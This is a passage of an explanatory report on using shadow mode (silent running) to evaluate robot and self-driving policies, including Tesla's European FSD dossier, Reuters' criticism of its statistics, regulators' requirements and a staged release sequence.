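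They compared eight policies on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, the world model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates, so a developer could use it to choose between two policies but not to estimate how often either one works. For the best policy, it also predicted which changes to a scene would reduce success most. Distracting toys mattered least, a new background mattered more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up mattered most. Across such changes, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86.

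A shadow log could supply the starting images for such a model, and eight seconds is long enough for a grasp. But contact with small objects is one of the model's acknowledged weaknesses. In one generated clip, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. If the model started from the cube example, it might well mispredict whether the finger lands on the cube.

World models are more clearly useful for scenes that are too dangerous to stage with a real person. Choromanski and colleagues generated a scene with a human hand near a red block and told the robot to grab the block quickly. In the generated video, the gripper touched the hand. They then reproduced the behaviour on a real robot with props.

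### Silent trials outside road vehicles

Few silent trials of other robots are public. No published results seem to exist for a policy that ran live on a surgical robot, warehouse arm, aircraft or ship with its outputs withheld. Companies may run such trials privately.

The closest documented case is a recording tool for robot arms. According to the project notes *Stage 0 — DAgger collection (limb)*, the policy first attempts the task, and if it drifts off course, a person takes over with pedals and a pair of hand-guided arms. The tool saves the person's commands alongside "what the policy would have produced", which the notes call a shadow stream, so the policy is in shadow mode during the correction. Unlike an ordinary shadow log, this one starts from a position the policy reached on its own, so it covers mistakes that a skilled operator would never make. The notes give instructions for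 using the tool but no results.

Other projects that might look like silent trials let the policy act under human supervision. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes a mode that alternates between the policy and a teleoperator and by default keeps only the human corrections. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) reports on a two-seat aeroplane whose autopilot flew while a safety pilot watched and could disengage it.

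Plus One Robotics used recordings to test a possible replacement for its crew chiefs. It collected 6,000 images of situations its robots had failed to handle, each with the crew chief's choice of the next package. On a held-out set of these images, the new system picked the same package less than 30% of the time, but expert crew chiefs found 80% of its choices acceptable. If both figures describe the same images, more than 70% of the choices that differed from the crew chief's were acceptable. The system still fell short of the crew chiefs, who succeed on the first attempt more than 95% of the time. Its average response time varied from 3 to 7 seconds, with delays of up to 22 seconds, probably because of load on the cloud servers. A live silent run would be a good way to measure these response times.

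Robot arms also need shadow mode less, because researchers can let them fail in a laboratory. *AutoEval* can run policies on real arms around the clock. Software detects success and a second policy puts the objects back, which cuts the human time needed by more than 99%. For one bench and a few objects, this is close to a real staging environment.

Surgical robots, by contrast, are probably the best candidates for shadow mode outside road vehicles. In many operations a surgeon at a console already controls the instruments through the robot's own cameras and joints, and a patient can't be reset after a failed test. But the instruments touch soft tissue for much of an operation, so the log would quickly stop matching what would have happened if the policy had been in control.

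## Shadow mode as evidence for release

A team can decide whether to release a new version of an online shop based on how it performed in a staging environment. A developer of driving software who has only a shadow log must make the same decision with less evidence. How much less depends on whether the developer would have used staging to find faults under realistic inputs, observe the effects of the software's actions, repeat a failure, or undo it.

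### Staging, one function at a time

Shadow mode is better than staging at finding faults under live inputs. A car in ordinary traffic encounters strange cases testers would not have thought of, in real rain and with real dirt on the camera. It is not better at finding faults that appear only in positions the policy's own driving would have led to.

A silent policy's actions are never carried out, so shadow mode cannot show their effects as a staging environment would. If the policy decides to merge ahead of a lorry, the next camera image still comes from a car that stayed behind it.

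A developer can partly reproduce a failure by running every later version on the saved clip. But the clip contains only the input, so some faults may not recur, such as a crash caused by the onboard computer overheating or a memory leak that built up for three hours before the clip began.

Shadow mode doesn't test how a policy recovers from its own mistakes. In a staging environment, testers can cause failures on purpose because they can restore the database afterwards. They can charge a dummy card twice or cut the connection halfway through a payment, then watch how the system recovers. A silent run also leaves nothing to undo, but that is because the policy's decisions, even the worst ones, only go into a log. The human driver keeps the car out of the situations from which the policy would have had to recover. Once the policy is driving, the developer can withdraw a faulty version overnight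 but can't undo a crash it has already caused.

### The case from mileage

Shadow mode still lets a developer evaluate a policy in real conditions, potentially over enormous mileage, with almost no added risk to the public.

Serious crashes are rare, so it takes a lot of driving to show that an automated car is safer than human drivers. Wachenfeld and Winner, who proposed the Darmstadt method, estimated in 2016 that it could take 6.6 billion test kilometres. Simple arithmetic gives a figure of that size. If human drivers have one fatal crash every 660 million km, they would average ten in 6.6 billion km, and a system twice as safe would average five. A system no safer than people would have five or fewer about 7% of the time, so a result of five would be fairly convincing evidence that the system is safer. Over a tenth of the distance, a system no safer than people would have no fatal crashes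 37% of the time, so a record without any would be weak evidence.

A hundred test cars, each covering 100,000 km a year, would need 660 years to drive Wachenfeld and Winner's 6.6 billion km. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier that the company prepared for European regulators, people in North America manually drove Teslas with active safety features about 25 billion miles (40 billion km) in the first ten months of 2025. A policy running silently in all of those cars would have passed 6.6 billion km in 50 days. The developer could then repeat the test for the next version, which matters because each update is, strictly speaking, a new policy.

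However, the human drivers produced the crash record over those kilometres. Over a distance *d*, the policy's own crash rate would have been

(*H* − *A* + *C*) / *d*

where *H* is the number of crashes the humans had, *A* is the number of those that the policy would have avoided, and *C* is the number of new crashes it would have caused. The developer knows *H* and *d*, and can often make a reasonable estimate of *A* by studying each crash. *C* is missing from the log because the policy never drove into anything.

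Suppose human drivers had ten fatal crashes in 6.6 billion km and the policy would have avoided eight of them. Judged on those ten crashes alone, the policy looks five times as safe as the drivers. But if it would also have caused eight fatal crashes of its own, it is exactly as dangerous. If it disagrees with the driver once every 10 km, there are 660 million disagreements. To show that the policy is safer, the developer would have to show that fewer than about one in 80 million of them would have led to a fatal crash. Simulation can help to estimate *C*, but no simulator of human reactions is nearly that accurate.

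Driving further doesn't help with this. It reduces the statistical uncertainty in *H* and *A*, and it adds more disagreements with unknown endings.

### What Musk told regulators to expect

Elon Musk made the mileage argument in an interview with Fortune (2015). He agreed with California's decision to keep fully autonomous cars off public roads for the time being, because the data to support them did not yet exist. He expected carmakers to get the data by running full autonomy in shadow mode and recording what would have happened if the car had been in total control. He thought regulators would be comfortable once it was "statistically clear that an autonomous car is safer".

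Tesla applied the same reasoning when it announced its new hardware in October 2016. The Verge's *Tesla’s new Autopilot will run in ‘shadow mode’* (2016) reported that the company had to prove to customers and regulators that the technology was safe, and would use shadow mode to gather statistics on the software's false positives and false negatives. Malay Mail (2016) reported that Musk hoped to one day impress regulators with a statistically significant amount of data showing that the technology would avoid crashes and save lives.

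A reviewer can usually identify an emergency brake's false positives and false negatives by checking whether there was anything to brake for. The terms are much less suitable for decisions such as a merge, where the right answer depends on how other drivers would have reacted. The plan was also to record accidents that the software might have caused, which is *C* again. Musk's argument therefore works for individual warning and braking functions but fails for a car in total control, which is what he wanted regulators to approve.

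### Tesla's European dossier

Tesla asked regulators to approve Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver watches. Reuters reports that Tesla shared its supporting dossier with EU member states' regulators in April 2026 and published it on 1 September.

None of the eight studies in the dossier uses shadow mode as evidence. The closest example is a programme called Golden Manual, in which trained operators manually drove nearly two million miles in Europe. Tesla says the programme collected labelled training data, separate from the data it used to validate the system, and doesn't mention running a policy silently in those cars. The 25 billion manual miles in North America serve only as a baseline for how often human drivers crash.

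Tesla relies mainly on miles driven with the system engaged. Its North American customers drove nearly two billion such miles in the first ten months of 2025. On highways, major collisions (those that set off an airbag or a similar restraint) were 45% less frequent than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. On other types of road, they were 40% to 69% less frequent.

The European evidence comes from Tesla's own test drivers. The dossier's overview gives 793,000 miles in eight countries, while the detailed study gives 993,940 miles across Europe. Tesla observed no collisions caused by the system's performance. This is limited evidence, because at the rates Tesla reports for its European customers driving by hand, the longer distance on the same mix of roads would have produced only about one collision, major or minor, with about a one-in-three chance of none.

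Tesla also drove fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen, 611 times in total. It counted each encounter with a junction, crossing, traffic light or similar feature as one scenario test, for a total of more than 230,000. The software passed a test if the safety driver didn't have to intervene. It passed 99% of the tests, and Tesla recorded no safety-critical events.

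The remaining 1% comes to 2,267 failed tests in about 22,900 km, or one every 10 km. One intervention at a junction might count as several failed tests, so there may have been fewer interventions than failures. The routes were deliberately difficult, and the software had not been trained on them. Stop signs were among its weaker points, with a pass rate of 93%. Because the drivers took over, nobody knows how many of the failures would have ended badly.

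These drives are closer to staging than a silent run is, because the software acts and other people respond to it. Tesla can also return to the same Barcelona roundabout 184 times, although the traffic is different on each visit.

They also produce evidence about the supervising driver, which a silent run can't. Tesla found that 2.5% of 513 million lane changes made by the system in North America came within seven seconds after a driver-monitoring warning. In Europe, 92% of its test drivers made at least one relevant visual check before moving right when the system was driving, compared with 81% when they were driving themselves. Trained test drivers are probably more careful supervisors than ordinary owners, though Tesla says a separate comparison with untrained drivers gave consistent results.

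### Tesla's caveats and Reuters' criticism

Engaged miles also have a selection problem, as Tesla acknowledges, because drivers choose when to switch the system on. The fleet studies separate types of road but don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If drivers tend to take over in heavy rain, the crashes that rain causes count as manual-driving crashes. Tesla therefore calls its comparisons observational associations, not causal estimates. It also says the fixed routes were not meant to be statistically representative of all the driving the system would do.

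Tesla was less careful in a slide presentation that one of its policy managers sent to Swedish regulators, described in Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (June 2026). According to the slides, Teslas using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver, and the system could have saved 32,000 lives. Researchers told Reuters that the 32,000 figure assumes FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle in the United States, including freight trucks and motorcycles.

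Reuters also found that Tesla had counted only crashes severe enough to set off airbags for its own cars, but compared them with an American crash rate that included much milder ones. The average vehicle on American roads is also far older than the average Tesla and lacks many newer safety features.

The dossier shows how much the choice of comparison matters. When Tesla compares only major collisions among its own cars, those using FSD go 1.7 to 3.2 times as far between collisions as those not using it, depending on the road. That would still be a large improvement if the system caused it. But North American cars using FSD did no better on highways than European customers driving by hand, with 0.118 major collisions per million miles against 0.117. Tesla also found that driving is generally safer in Europe, so this comparison may be unfair to the system.

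Newer figures have some of the same problems. Reuters reports that Tesla counted 12 collisions involving cars with FSD and 627 involving manually driven ones, over more than 100 million km of driving in five European countries between April and August 2026. Nobody can compare the two counts without knowing how far each group drove.

Dudley Curtis of the European Transport Safety Council, a watchdog group, told Reuters that Tesla should give its data to a university and have a qualified researcher verify it. Miles driven in shadow mode would need such checks even more. Outsiders have some chance of counting real crashes, because a crash can leave a damaged car, an insurance claim and perhaps a police report. The only evidence that a silent policy "would have avoided" a crash is the developer's log and the developer's interpretation of it.

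Tesla's decision to leave out silent running doesn't prove that regulators would have rejected it, because Tesla had little reason to offer weaker evidence. By 2026 its customers had driven 6.5 billion miles with FSD engaged. Tesla could collect those miles largely because the United States, unlike Europe, does not require approval before a carmaker releases a driver-assistance system. Much of the evidence it then took to Europe came from American roads. A company without such a fleet might have had to submit its silent logs, and regulators would then have had to decide how much weight to give them.

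### What regulators ask for

In Europe, a driver-assistance system normally has to comply with UN Regulation 171. Tesla argues that FSD can't comply, because it learned to drive from human examples and the regulation restricts what such a system may do. Tesla asked for five exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which covers new technology that existing rules don't fit. One would let the car exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic. To get the exemptions, Tesla has to show that the system is at least as safe as one that follows the rules.

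The Dutch regulator RDW approved the system for the Netherlands in April 2026, after more than a year of testing and discussion. It told Reuters that it doesn't rely on "marketing claims or external statistics" and performs its own tests on public roads and test tracks. It also said it had validated, tested and audited the data Tesla collected. It didn't specify the kind of data, which may have included silent logs.

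Outsiders can't check this because RDW regards the details as commercial secrets. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that regulators in six other European countries also refused to release test data. But the Norwegian authority said the Dutch data differed from the statistics on Tesla's website, which make the cars look safer.

Other governments' concerns are about what happens when the system drives. France's transport minister objected to speeding and to weak checks on the driver's attention. Finland's agency asked whether drivers could regain control safely after a sudden mistake, although it also said the system often made safer decisions than a human. Shadow mode cannot answer Finland's question, because the driver never gives up control.

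Approval for the whole EU requires the votes of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the meeting expected to consider approval has moved to 15 December. A vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, may take place then, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

UN guidelines for more highly automated cars combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety work with simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after release. A manufacturer could present shadow-mode results in the audit, although shadow mode isn't one of the listed methods. The results would fit best under ISO 21448, which covers hazards other than malfunctions, because that standard requires manufacturers to look for dangerous situations they don't yet know about.

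The United States leaves more to the manufacturer, so a company there can run software silently and then release it to customers' cars whenever it considers the software ready. The regulator, NHTSA, mostly acts after release and depends on the crash data it collects. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) argues that Tesla's misleading statistics exposed "dangerous gaps" in that collection. California regulates the testing of autonomous vehicles, but Tesla held that silent software doesn't make a car autonomous, so its silently running cars added nothing to its official test record there.

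### The theory exam and the practical exam

Utesch and colleagues point out that an inspector can't judge a neural network by reading its source code, because the code describes how the network learns, not what it will do at a junction. Societies already license people to drive without being able to inspect how they make decisions. A learner takes a theory exam and then a practical one. Utesch and colleagues compare shadowing to the theory exam, and supervised driving, which can help decide whether the technology is safe enough, to the practical exam.

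A silent run should come before a supervised drive, and a policy that misses pedestrians in the silent run should go no further. Finding them all justifies a supervised drive but not release, because a silent run, like a learner's theory exam, doesn't test whether the driver can control the vehicle.

Shadow mode otherwise differs from a theory exam because the log contains whatever situations came up on the road, most of them easy, rather than questions an examiner chose to cover the subject. The examiner also has the correct answers, while for many situations in the log the only answer available is what the human driver did.

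Utesch and colleagues also point out that a human candidate has 16 to 21 years of experience moving around in the world, much of it as a pedestrian or cyclist. An examiner who sees her yield correctly at three crossings can reasonably assume that she understands crossings, whereas software that does the same may fail at the fourth because of an unusual shadow. Utesch and colleagues therefore expect that the human test would need adapting, and propose supplementing the exams with two other methods. One uses controlled experiments, like those psychologists run on people, to work out how the network makes decisions. The other is penetration testing, in which testers use what they know about the system to provoke errors with as little effort as possible.

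### A release sequence

A developer can use shadow mode as the entry to a sequence of tests, with each stage answering a question that the previous ones left open:

| Stage | Question it first answers | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Does the software perceive real traffic correctly, and where does it disagree with drivers? | Almost none on the road |
| Simulation | What might follow from the policy's own actions? | A wrong model makes an unsafe policy look safe |
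| Test track | Does a real car do what the policy commands? | Injury to test staff |
| Supervised driving | How do other road users and the supervisor respond? | The public is exposed to the policy's mistakes, and the supervisor may react too late |
| Limited driverless service | Can the policy cope when nobody corrects it? | Nobody in the car can take over |

A policy running in shadow mode might propose joining a motorway 20 metres ahead of a faster lorry. The developer can check whether it detected the lorry, how accurately it estimated the lorry's speed, and how often it proposes such merges. If it overestimated the gap, the developer can stop there and fix the software without having put anyone in danger.

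If the detection is good, the developer can simulate the merge with a range of reaction times for the lorry driver and decide how large a gap the policy must leave. The developer then checks on a test track that a real car accelerates as the simulation assumed, with a soft target or a professional driver in place of the lorry. A car that takes half a second longer to respond than it did in simulation would need a larger gap.

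Supervised trials on a public motorway are the first to show how lorry drivers who don't know about the test react to the policy. If they brake hard much more often than the simulation predicted, the developer should correct the simulation. Starting with wide gaps and light traffic limits the harm if the prediction is wrong.

A good record under supervision reflects both the policy and the human supervising it. Tesla defends FSD on this basis, writing that its safety is "not contingent on flawless performance" because the driver can take over and the car monitors the driver's attention. This is a reasonable argument for approving a supervised system, but it also means that the same record can't justify removing the driver.

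Driverless service should therefore begin small. Suppose that, unknown to the developer, the policy causes a fatal crash every 66 million km, ten times the human rate assumed earlier. A hundred driverless cars, each covering 100,000 km a year, would cause one about every six or seven years. A million cars, each driving 40 km a day, would cause about 220 a year. The developer would probably learn nothing about deaths from the small service's first year, but minor collisions and cars stuck in junctions are much more common and would give the developer a reason to stop before expanding.

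The sequence repeats with the next version, but silent running is now more informative because the new version can run silently while the current one drives the car. The new version therefore encounters the positions that driving software gets into, including awkward ones that a good human driver would have avoided.
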